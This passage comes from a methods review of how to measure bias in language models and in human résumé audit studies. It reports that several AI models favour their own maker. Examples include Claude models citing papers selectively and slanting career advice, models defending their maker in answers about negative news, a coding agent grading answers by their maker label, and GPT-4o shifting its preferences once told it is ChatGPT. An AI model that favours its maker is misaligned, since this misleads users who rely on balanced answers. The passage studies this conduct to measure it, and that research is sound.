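Subtracting the second score from the first and halving the result cancels *m* and gives *b* − *a*. This method recovers only the difference between the companies. Adding ten points to the attractiveness of all four would leave every score unchanged, so even a full set of pairs cannot show whether a model is biased for or against the companies as a group.

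Each model answered 100 times for each ordered pair. All the Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini showed a slight one against Google.

Part of the effect came from which papers the model cited. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of answers when Anthropic made the offer and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving more when Anthropic made the offer, with an average score of 60 compared with 53.

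The 600 answers per model that did not involve its maker provide a baseline. Fable's scores were close to that baseline when Anthropic was the employer and clearly higher when Anthropic made the offer. The formulas above hold only if a company is equally attractive in both roles, which does not seem to be true here. A test with Anthropic only as the current employer would have shown little difference from the baseline.

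Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They developed most of the tests on Claude models and kept the ones that worked, which probably makes Claude look worse than the others.

### The average of a large population

A tester can avoid choosing rivals by comparing the target with the average of many companies. Elbouanani and colleagues wrote roughly 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks: judging sentiment, financial risk, breaches of regulations and the quality of products or services. Each sentence contains a gap for a company name and enough information to determine the right label. They filled every gap with each of 1,200 names.

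For each name and sentence, they calculated an expected score *s* from the probabilities a model gave to the labels. On the quality task, for example, "excellent" counts 5 and "high" counts 4, so a model that gives them probabilities of 40% and 60% has an expected score of 4.4. They then standardised it:

**δ = (s − μ) / σ**

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all 1,200 companies' scores in the same sentence. If μ is 4.2 and σ is 0.2, a company with a score of 4.4 gets a δ of +1. Averaging δ over the sentences and then over the tasks gives the company's bias score.

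| Most favoured | Score | Least favoured | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | +0.82 | PDVSA (Venezuela's state oil company) | −0.59 |
| Microsoft | +0.69 | Zimbabwe Defence Industries | −0.54 |
| Coca-Cola | +0.64 | National Railways of Zimbabwe | −0.38 |
| LVMH | +0.64 | Military Industry Corporation | −0.34 |
| Toyota | +0.57 | TEPCO (operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant) | −0.28 |

This baseline is less arbitrary than a single rival, and it puts all the companies on one scale, but each company's δ depends on which others are on the list. Suppose the company with an expected score of 4.4 is compared only with large American technology firms, whose average is 4.45 and whose standard deviation is 0.05. Its δ falls from +1 to −1, although the model's answers have not changed. The sign changes because the new average is above the company's score, as can happen with any new control. The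 gap is only 0.05, but it counts as a full standard deviation because σ is small in a group of similar companies.

Elbouanani and colleagues included 200 companies from each of six regions, so their list has as many from Oceania as from Asia. This keeps American firms from dominating the average, but it probably also fills the list with companies that are much less famous than Google. The five most favoured companies are all household names, and some of Google's +0.82 is probably due to its fame.

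The average δ in each sentence is zero by construction. If a model gave every company an extra half point for having a name, no score would change. If it treated 100 companies more harshly, the scores of the other 1,100 would rise. A positive score therefore means that the model rates a company above the list's average, not that it is biased in the company's favour in absolute terms.

A tester can get closer to a matched comparison by using only part of the list, for example by comparing Google with the other North American technology companies. The gap between Google and Microsoft, 0.13, does not depend on μ.

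The sixteen models, made by Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and Cohere, put Google at the top. So if Google's own Gemini also rated Google highly, that would not be enough to show that it favours its maker.

### Crossed designs

Crossed designs deal with this problem by having several companies' models judge the same set of companies. In the following invented example, models rate how favourable they are to a company in their answers about negative news stories, on a scale from 1 to 5:

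| | Stories about firm A | Stories about other firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's model | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Other firms' models | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Firm A's model treats stories about firm A 0.4 points more favourably than stories about other firms. This looks like loyalty, but the other firms' models also treat them 0.3 points more favourably, perhaps because firm A's scandals are milder. Only the remaining 0.1 points to partiality:

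**(3.4 − 3.0) − (3.1 − 2.8) = 0.1**

The calculation also removes the effect of firm A's model being more lenient than the others toward every entity. A tester who compared only the two scores in the first column would have reported a partiality of 0.3.

A crossed design needs at least three makers to show which model favours its own maker. With only two, the crossed difference is the sum of both models' biases, so a result of 0.1 could mean that A's model favours A, that B's model favours B, or both.

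A grading test by Betley and colleagues shows how a third maker can help. They gave a spreadsheet of questions, with four answers each, to coding agents (programs that let a model read and write files). Claude Haiku 4.5 had written every answer, but random labels attributed them to two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. An unbiased grader would pick each label 25% of the time.

On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent, Codex, chose the two equally often. The crossed difference, which is Claude Code's gap minus Codex's, is therefore about 11 points. However, an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen also favoured the Anthropic labels, although no label named an Alibaba model. Part of Claude Code's preference may therefore reflect the reputation of Anthropic's models, and the same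 effect might mask a bias towards OpenAI in Codex's even split.

On everyday chat questions, Codex preferred GPT-4o to Claude Opus 3, and Claude Code again preferred Opus 3. When Betley and colleagues asked the Claude model directly, it had rated Opus 3 below GPT-4o for such questions, so a belief that Opus 3 was better probably doesn't explain its choice. On proofs, its ratings and choices agreed. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Naming the two permitted columns removed it in both.

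### Negative news about seven AI companies

Finke and Casper ran the largest crossed test of this kind. They selected 206 negative news stories about Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and had three models from each company discuss them, 21 models in all. Most of the stories came from an automated search of the *New York Times* and the technology forum Hacker News, and the rest from four outside experts and a manual search for stories about the two Chinese companies.

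The models received the stories in 25 prompt templates. Some asked for a summary or a fact check, and others asked whether the user should boycott the company or whether the company should replace its leadership. Judge models scored the language, content and completeness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Finke and Casper averaged the three scores. They published their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment.

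Their regression does the same job as the subtraction above, but for all the models and stories at once:

**score = average + model + story + judge + template + θ × own + error**

The model term accounts for how lenient a model is in general, the story term for how bad the story is, the judge term for how strict the judge is, and the template term for how much the question invites harsh answers. The variable *own* is +½ if the story is about the model's maker and −½ otherwise, so θ is the extra favour a model shows its maker after accounting for these effects.

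Finke and Casper scaled θ to run from −1 to 1. A company would reach 1 if its models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. Since the original scale spans four points, the 0.1 in the invented example would be a θ of 0.025.

| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
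| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

To test these figures, Finke and Casper shuffled the unexplained parts of the scores a million times and checked how often chance produced a θ as large. The first four remained highly significant after a correction for testing seven companies. The effect is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI.

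The intervals for the other three results are narrow enough to rule out a partiality as large as the estimate for OpenAI, the smallest of the four positive ones. These results also make it less likely that every model learned to defend its maker simply from being told who made it, since Google's and Meta's models should then have done so too. DeepSeek's result is unlikely to reflect a general loyalty to Chinese companies, since Alibaba's models showed nothing similar, though the set contained few stories about either firm.

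Partiality varied between models from the same company: it was 0.133 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.048 for the newer V4 Pro. At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model had the lowest estimate or tied for it. Developers may be reducing the problem, newer models may be better at detecting tests, or the pattern may be a coincidence.

These results agree only partly with those of Betley and colleagues. In both studies, Claude models favoured Anthropic and Google's models did not favour Google. But GPT-5.5 was neutral in the bubble and AGI questions and slightly partial to OpenAI here, at 0.031. The tasks are very different, because a hostile article about a model's maker leaves the model far more room to defend the company than an investor's passing mention does. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest bias in the bubble question but was the least partial of the three Claude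 models on news stories, so a score on one task does not reliably predict a score on another.

The estimates also apply only to the models and stories in the study. To generalise to other names, a tester can treat the tested names as a sample and model them with random effects.

### What crossing cannot remove

A crossed design removes effects of the model alone and of the company alone, but not effects specific to a particular pairing of the two. These can have causes other than partiality.

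The most obvious alternative explanation is that a model may have more information about its maker than about other companies, because its training data included the maker's own documents. It could then add context that rival models lack, and the judge would score its answer as more favourable. Finke and Casper cite an article in which OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek V4 Pro called it an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor and pointed out that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over scraping. The reply is convenient for DeepSeek, but the lawsuits are also relevant, and a regression cannot show whether convenience or relevance matters more.

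Finke and Casper adjusted for one kind of knowledge, whether a story appeared before or after a model's training data ended. This hardly changed the estimates, and Anthropic's fell only from 0.047 to 0.045. But the adjustment doesn't account for how much a model had learned about each company by the end of its training data.

A keyword search flagged suspicions of fabrication in 22% of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic stories and 9% of their answers about stories on other companies. Loyalty could explain the difference, but so could better knowledge of Anthropic, if an article did not fit what the model had learned. A tester could run a knowledge probe of each model for each company, or give all the models the same background facts, and see whether the partiality shrinks.

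Bias against a firm in its rivals' models is another possible explanation. In the invented example, firm A's partiality would also be 0.1 if its own model were fair and every other firm's model scored firm A 0.1 too low. This seems less likely when the models come from six other companies, but they might share a bias learned from the same news coverage.

The crossed design also requires the other models to identify themselves correctly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were. The question was leading, but if a rival's model sometimes identifies itself as Claude, it may also favour Anthropic, which would make the crossed estimate for Anthropic too low.

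### Changing who the model thinks it is

Lehr and colleagues held knowledge constant by keeping the model and the entities the same and changing only the identity the model was told it had. In the system prompt, the operator's instructions that precede a conversation, they told GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT or that it was a competitor such as Gemini. Since the model had the same training in both cases, a difference in its answers cannot come from knowing more about one company.

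In the main test, the model received a list of eight good words, such as "love" and "peace", and eight bad ones, such as "war" and "agony", and had to write one of two names after each word. The score is the share of words that favoured the first name, so 50% means no preference.

The idea came from a failed replication. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for 98% of the words. Through the API, the figure was 53%, which was not significantly different from an even split. The website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, but the API does not. When Lehr and colleagues told the model through the API that it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%.

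The same line also changed how the models treated the companies and their chief executives:

| Model | Preference measured | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% | 60.7 |
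| GPT-4o | Sam Altman (OpenAI) over Sundar Pichai (Google) | 38.0% | 9.0% | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 80.2% | 66.5% | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 97.3% | 95.9% | 1.4 |

The fifth row shows why a matched rival is not enough. Telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT raised the share for Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by 29 points, but the model still preferred Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai's better reputation hid the model's partiality to Altman, so a simple comparison of the two would have suggested a bias against its own maker. In the last two rows, Pichai's share was already so high that identity could raise it only a little.

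Lehr and colleagues also invented a model, Kingo, and a developer for it, Ramp AI. Models that were told they were Kingo preferred Kingo, and they preferred Ramp AI to the real companies it was compared with, though they could not have learned anything good about either name in training. An invented name can therefore do very well in a test if the model is told the name is its own, so any penalty for unfamiliarity seems small compared with the effect of identity in this game.

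The word game exaggerates, however. The model has to give "agony" to somebody, so even a slight leaning can produce a score near 100%. More realistic decisions gave much smaller effects. In one, a hospital asked about the safety of a medical chatbot, and the models answered on a seven-point scale:

| Model and stated identity | Chatbot runs on its true maker's model | Chatbot runs on the rival's model | Difference |
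|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told it is ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 | +0.15 |
| GPT-4o, told it is Gemini | 4.57 | 5.11 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told it is Gemini | 3.84 | 3.90 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told it is ChatGPT | 3.64 | 3.97 | −0.33 |

Subtracting one difference from the other gives an identity effect of 0.70 points for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Gemini. Gemini did not rate its own chatbot as safer in either condition, so a test without the false identity would have missed its bias. Across twelve comparisons involving job candidates, security software and chatbots, the effect was always in the same direction and was significant in eleven.

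A model told that it is ChatGPT may be playing a part, writing what a spokesperson for ChatGPT would write. Lehr and colleagues argue against this because the effect barely weakened when they also told the models to be neutral and unbiased. That is not conclusive, since a spokesperson can claim to be neutral and still promote the company. They have stronger evidence against another explanation, that mentioning a name is enough to make a model favor it. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not create a preference for GPT, and often increased the preference for the other model.

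A false identity also can't reveal loyalty that a developer has trained into a model and that persists regardless of the system prompt. The method works only if the model accepts the false identity. In the bubble question, Claude models often mentioned their link to Anthropic although the user had not brought it up, so they might not accept that they were Gemini.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether a model accepted the identity they gave it by replacing the good and bad words with words such as "me" and "them". When they told Gemini that it was Claude, it matched only 4% of these words in a way that fitted its true identity, and its preference for Gemini over Claude fell from 90% to 12%. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, it still matched 44% of the words that way, and its preference for Gemini over GPT fell from 99% only to 56%.

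## What audit studies of people found about names

Social scientists were using audit studies to compare names long before anyone tested a language model, and they still disagree about what a difference in results between two names measures. These studies use first names to signal race or gender. But a first name can also suggest class, age or nationality, so choosing a control name for a person raises the same problems as choosing one for a company.

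### Nearly 5,000 résumés

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 made-up résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, office and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and one résumé in each pair had a distinctively Black name. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted how often employers phoned or emailed to arrange an interview.

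Bertrand and Mullainathan took first names from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. For each name, they divided its frequency in one racial group by its frequency in the other, and they looked for the highest ratios, such as Aisha's, which was 209. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they associated with it. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records, because many people did not associate them with that race. This left nine names for each combination of race and sex.

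Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. The names were assigned at random, so they must have caused the 3.2-percentage-point gap. An applicant with a Black name would have needed about eight more years of experience to make up for it. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

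### Callbacks for individual names

Callback rates also varied a lot between names in the same group:

| Group | Lowest callback rate | Highest callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| White women | Emily, 7.9% | Carrie and Kristen, 13.1% |
| Black women | Aisha, 2.2% | Ebony, 9.6% |
| White men | Todd, 5.9% | Brad, 15.9% |
| Black men | Rasheed, 3.0% | Jermaine, 9.6% |

Bertrand and Mullainathan would have found a callback rate 1.7 percentage points higher for the Black name if they had used only Emily and Ebony, and 12.9 points higher for the White name if they had used only Brad and Rasheed.

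Much of this variation could be chance. Each woman's name appeared on about 200 résumés and each man's name on about 70. If a name's true callback rate is 8%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 1.9 percentage points with 200 résumés and 3.2 with 70. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether callback rates differed between names within each group, and found significant differences only among the Black women's names.

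### Race or social class

The main objection to the experiment is that distinctively Black names also suggest a poorer background. Using Californian birth records, Fryer and Levitt (2004) found in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* that these names were more common in poorer neighbourhoods and among children of less educated parents. The names had become a strong signal of class only for people born in the previous two decades.

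Black and White children's names had also grown very different. Marginal Revolution's *If Shemekia were Sally would she earn more?* (2003) quotes the working paper's finding that more than 40% of Black girls born in California in recent years had a name that none of the roughly 100,000 White girls born there the same year received.

Fryer and Levitt found no link between a distinctively Black name and worse outcomes later in life once they accounted for a child's circumstances at birth. In the working paper, they argue that this result is compatible with the callback gap. For example, an employer who ignores a résumé because of the name might have rejected the same applicant after an interview, in which case the name would not change who gets the job.

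Simonsohn (2015), in *How to Study Discrimination (or Anything) With Names; If You Must*, asks readers to imagine a film in which a Black lawyer defends a Black drug dealer, and one is called Greg and the other Jamal. Most people would guess that Greg is the lawyer. If employers also infer class from names, the callback gap may not be due to race alone.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had anticipated this objection. As a measure of class, they used the share of babies with each name whose mothers had finished high school:

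| Group | Names in the experiment | All babies in the group | Rank correlation with callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 91.7% | 83.9% | −0.32 |
| Black women | 61.0% | 70.2% | −0.38 |
| White men | 91.7% | 83.5% | −0.03 |
| Black men | 66.7% | 68.9% | −0.60 |

The chosen names exaggerate the class difference between the races. Among women, the gap in mothers' education is about 31 points for the names in the experiment and 14 points for all babies. But if employers had been reacting to class, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each group. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups, although never significant.

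Addresses were another way to test whether Black names hurt applicants by suggesting poverty. If they did, an address in a better neighbourhood should have offset that impression and helped applicants with Black names more than those with white names. It helped both groups about equally.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also considered whether employers avoid any name that seems odd, which would be a human version of the unfamiliarity penalty. They found that more common names did not consistently get more callbacks, and they point out that the Black names were not rare among Black Americans. Still, a name common among Black Americans may be unfamiliar to a White employer.

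Simonsohn was not convinced by the checks on class, because they used noisy measures and small samples. With nine names in a group, a rank correlation has to be about 0.7 to be significant, so the test would have missed a moderate effect.

The White and Black names also don't overlap in class. Carrie had the lowest figure for mothers' education of any White name, at 80.7%, but this was still higher than for any Black name, so no comparison in the experiment holds class constant. The closest women's names, Carrie and Aisha (77.2%), had callback rates of 13.1% and 2.2%. A class explanation predicts the opposite, but a single pair is weak evidence.

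In response to a request from Simonsohn, Mullainathan doubted that a study of race should control for class at all, since the two are correlated in real life. They disagree partly about which question the study should answer. A study of how employers treat people called Lakisha should include the effect of class, but a study of whether employers treat Black and White applicants of the same class differently has to remove it.

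### How often people read the intended race

Employers can only discriminate by race on the basis of a name if the name suggests a race to them. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in an online survey which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. He chose the first names from New York birth records and showed some of them with a surname. The table groups the names by how many of the mothers who chose them had been to college:

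| Mothers' education | Black names read as Black | White names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of names | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The figures for White first names are fairly low because some of them were paired with Black or Hispanic surnames. People read White first names as White 92.4% of the time when the surname was also White.

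Birth records alone can't show how clearly a name signals race. For both Jabari and DaQuan, about 92% of children with the name have Black mothers, but 57% of the mothers who chose Jabari had been to college, compared with 13% of those who chose DaQuan. Names like DaQuan are clearer cues for race, and they are also the most likely to suggest a poorer background.

This can change the measured gap even if employers don't care about class. Suppose an applicant loses 3 points if the employer reads the name as Black and none otherwise. Names in the lowest quarter would then produce a gap of 0.918 × 3 = 2.8 points, and names in the highest quarter a gap of 0.595 × 3 = 1.8 points.

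Surnames also affect which race people infer from a first name. People read Black first names as Black 82.5% of the time with a Black surname, 75.0% with no surname and 66.5% with a White one. Suitable Black surnames are hard to find because only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames in the United States belong mostly to Black people.

Gaddis found 89 audit studies that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third had reused the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from another published list.

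### Different names and no gap

In 2016, Deming and colleagues published an audit study of for-profit colleges that also varied applicants' names. They sent 10,484 résumés, more than twice as many as Bertrand and Mullainathan. The callback rate for White names was 0.4 percentage points lower than for Black and Hispanic names combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ruled out a White advantage of more than about 0.5 points.

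In *Greg vs. Jamal*, Simonsohn (2016) suspected that the choice of names explained the different result. The new study's Black names included Malik, Darius and Andre, which sounded less poor to him than the earlier study's Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal. He showed 202 people one Black name from each study and asked them to compare the two on social status. They rated the new study's names higher, by more than he had expected.

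Simonsohn tested the new names on another 201 people to see whether employers might not have recognised them as Black. These people read the new names as Black somewhat less often than the old ones, but far more often than the control names. A weaker cue might therefore have reduced the gap, but probably not removed it.

Simonsohn concludes that the older result is as consistent with discrimination by class as by race. At least three other studies had found fewer callbacks for Black names, but those names also seemed to him to suggest low status.

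He calls this conclusion tentative, partly because the studies differ in many other ways. The new study was also flawed because its computer program did not record which résumés had Black names and which had Hispanic ones. If employers penalised the Black names and favoured the Hispanic ones, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Nineteen names in each group

A much larger experiment could measure the differences between individual names more precisely. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent almost 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, the nine from Bertrand and Mullainathan and ten from a database of North Carolina speeding tickets. Adding surnames gave them about 500 full names per group.

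Kline and colleagues found that employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Although the average first name appeared on about 1,100 applications, they found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex, or between surnames of the same race.

The effect of a woman's name depended on the applicant's race, raising the contact rate by 0.7 points for White applicants and lowering it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. The racial gap should therefore be larger between Emily and Lakisha than between Greg and Jamal.

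*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later estimated how much contact rates would vary between the 76 first names without sampling error. The standard deviation was about 1.0 percentage point across all names, and 1.1 points when counting only differences between the four race-and-sex groups. The second figure can exceed the first only because both are estimates. Race and sex therefore seem to explain nearly all of the variation between names.

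They also estimated the distribution of contact rates without using the race labels. Most names fell near 22.6% or 24.4%, close to the average rates for Black and White names. When they ranked the names by contact rate, only eight of the top 38 were Black.

The best reply to the objection that employers were reacting mainly to class is probably that contact rates did not vary widely among names of the same race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) used five surveys to show that names suggest class as well as race. According to Kline and colleagues, the perceived class of names in that study varies about as much within a race as between races. If employers had been reacting mainly to class, contact rates should therefore also have varied widely within each race.

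The reply is weaker for jobs where the employer might care about an applicant's background. A law firm might care whether a trainee grew up poor, even if a large retailer may not care about this when hiring a cashier. The experiment also used only common, highly distinctive names, and a Black name that suggests a wealthy family might have done better than any of them.

The results support using many names, because an average over 19 names depends little on any one of them. But as Simonsohn points out, adding names does not remove an association that most of them share, such as one with poverty.

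### Choosing names from rated lists

Researchers can now look up how people perceive a name before using it. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) presents a database with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames. For 336 of the first names, it also has ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics. Crabtree and co-authors published another database, in which Americans judged the race, income, education and citizenship suggested by 600 names. The citizenship judgments help identify names that sound foreign.

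Suppose a researcher needs a White control for a Black name and has these ratings, which are invented:

| Name | Read as intended race | Class (1 to 7) | Education (1 to 7) | Seems foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | 91% | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| White name A | 97% | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3% |
| White name B | 90% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5% |
| White name C | 93% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 38% |

Name A is the clearest cue for race, but it would add a large difference in class. Name C matches on class and education but seems foreign to many people. Name B is the best control, even though slightly fewer people read it as White. The researcher should repeat this comparison for several pairs of names and check that the two sets also match on average.

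Closely matched names can be hard to find. Gaddis's results suggest that matching on class often means choosing names that signal race less clearly, because people are less likely to recognise names as Black when educated mothers chose them, or as White when less educated mothers did. For example, only 56% of people read Cheyanne as White, even with a White surname.

Ratings of a name's social class may partly reflect race. If people assume that Black Americans are poorer on average, they may rate a name as lower in class because it sounds Black. Matching on these ratings would then pair ordinary Black names with White names that sound unusually poor, and the comparison would leave out the part of people's reaction to race that comes from this assumption about class.

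Researchers can also match names on facts about the people who have them. In a study of whether people prefer spouses with names like their own, Simonsohn needed control names for Eric to test whether men called Eric marry women called Erica unusually often. He chose Joseph, Frank and Carl because the wives of men with those names had the mix of names most similar to that of Erics' wives, leaving out names that begin with E. As controls for Jamal, he suggests non-Black names whose bearers have similar jobs or live in similar areas.

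### Identical résumés and unequal uncertainty

Even with perfectly matched names, an employer may treat two applicants who look equally good on paper differently, despite believing that their groups are equally good on average. This can happen if the employer thinks that one group varies more in qualities the résumé does not show. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in the early 1990s when criticising audits that sent matched pairs of people to apply for jobs in person, but it also applies to résumé audits.

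For example, suppose an employer expects applicants with a certain résumé to score 60 out of 100 on average, whatever their group, and the job requires 70. The employer thinks that scores have a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. If scores follow a normal distribution, these are the chances that an applicant is good enough:

| Résumé suggests | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
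| 60 points | 2% | 16% |
| 80 points | 98% | 84% |

An employer may think that groups A and B are equal on average but that group B varies more. If the employer invites the applicants most likely to be good enough, it will prefer group B when the résumés are weaker, because more of that group's members are far above average. When the résumés are stronger, it will prefer group A, because fewer of that group's members are far below average. An audit that uses only one kind of résumé could therefore find discrimination in either direction.

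Sending résumés of different quality is a useful way to check whether a preference between names reverses as quality changes. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment it did not, and White names did better with both the stronger and the weaker résumés. But the two kinds of résumé were not very different, and a reversal might have appeared over a wider range. Bertrand and Mullainathan also doubt that employers found the same résumé less informative for Black applicants, because employers could easily verify many of the qualifications, such as a software certificate.

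The same problem can arise with companies. A tester may give a language model identical facts about Microsoft and an unknown supplier, but the model's predictions may still be less certain for the unknown one. If asked whether to sign a contract, a cautious model might reject the unknown supplier even if it predicts equal performance from both. Its answer to a question about expected performance should depend less on this uncertainty.

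### No name is neutral

A common White name such as Emily signals race and gender, as a Black name such as Lakisha does, so it is not a neutral baseline. People in Gaddis's survey could answer "none" if they did not associate a name with any race, but they did so only 4.8% of the time.

Babies given the White names used in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had better-educated mothers than White babies in general. Part of the 3.2-point gap in callbacks could therefore come from employers favoring names like Emily and Greg, but, as in a comparison of two rival firms, the gap alone does not show how much.

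Even very common names convey other information. Simonsohn discusses a well-known study of gender bias that compared an applicant called Jennifer with one called John. Jennifer was the most popular name for American girls from 1970 to 1984, while John has been popular for over a century, so only Jennifer suggests a particular age. The researchers replied that the applications described both as recent graduates, which made their ages clear. Simonsohn prefers to avoid names where possible, for example by using only "he" or "she" to signal gender.

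It is hard to change only the race that a name suggests. To separate race from class, Simonsohn suggests comparing Jamal with a White name that also suggests low status, such as Billy Bob. The two names would be more similar in class, but many Americans would also associate Billy Bob with the rural South.

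## Names of people in tests of language models

Language models learn what names suggest from human-written text, so the associations that complicated the human audits can also affect tests of models. Both kinds of test need more than one name per group.

Other parts of the method carry over less well. Kline and colleagues sent applications to 108 companies, whereas a tester who sends a million prompts to one model learns about only that model. People usually recognise Lakisha as a Black name, but a model may infer no race from it and still answer differently because the name is rare or the tokeniser splits it.

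### Different names from the same group

Nayeem and Rafiei looked for differences of this kind between names of the same race and gender. They built 200 pairs in which one name was a single token in Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 3B, and the other took two or three tokens. The names in each pair were similar in length and about equally common among Florida's voters.

Each prompt described an applicant for a fellowship, an internship or a loan, or a patient with chest pain, and ended with words such as "In one adjective, Emily seems". Nayeem and Rafiei read off the probabilities of various adjectives at a middle layer instead of using the model's answer. They weighted each adjective from −5 to 5 by how favourable it was or, for the patient, how worrying.

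On average, the single-token names scored higher in all four settings, by 0.13 for the fellowship and 0.05 for the loan. Most of this difference came from Qwen. The gaps in Llama were at most 0.03, and in Ministral the gap for the loan was reversed. By the final layer, the average gap had shrunk for the fellowship and reversed for the internship and the patient. The experiment therefore shows that models process names differently for reasons other than race and gender, but not that people whose names are split into several tokens get worse answers. Rarity could still be the cause, because the number of voters with a name is only a rough guide to how often the name occurs in training text.

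A comparison of names by race can reflect these differences. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear race and gender, 65% of White men's names were single tokens in at least one tokeniser, compared with 12% of Black women's names.

### Four ways to signal a user's race

A tester can also signal race without a name. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several cues using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether something that had happened to the user was illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender, which the prompts signalled in four ways:

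- a first name in a memory line, such as "User name is Tyrone"
- African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect, in place of standard American English
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- an explicit label, such as "User is a Black male"

Tonneau and colleagues used three published lists of names, taking from each the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. The lists had few names in common, except that two shared about a third of their Black names.

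For every prompt, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one. They then checked whether different cues for the same race shifted the answers to the same prompts in the same way:

| Cues compared | Average correlation between the shifts |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | 0.7 |
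| AAVE and other cues | 0.49 |

The 0.99 correlation among the three lists doesn't show that they give the same picture of racial bias. The shifts for Black names and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so most of the pattern seems to come from adding a memory line with any name in it. If this line raised the suggested salary for one job and lowered it for another, whatever the name, the three lists would agree almost perfectly even in a model that ignored race.

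### How often a single cue misleads

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. All the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.08. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, they recorded whether each cue favoured Black users, White users or neither, and compared this result with the result for most cues.

A test with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. For both race and gender, eight of the nine combinations had at least two cues that pointed in opposite directions by more than chance would explain.

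Names rarely gave a different direction from the majority for race and never did for gender, while AAVE did in six of the nine combinations and earlier conversations did in five. The 32.4% is therefore not the risk that a test using names will give the wrong direction.

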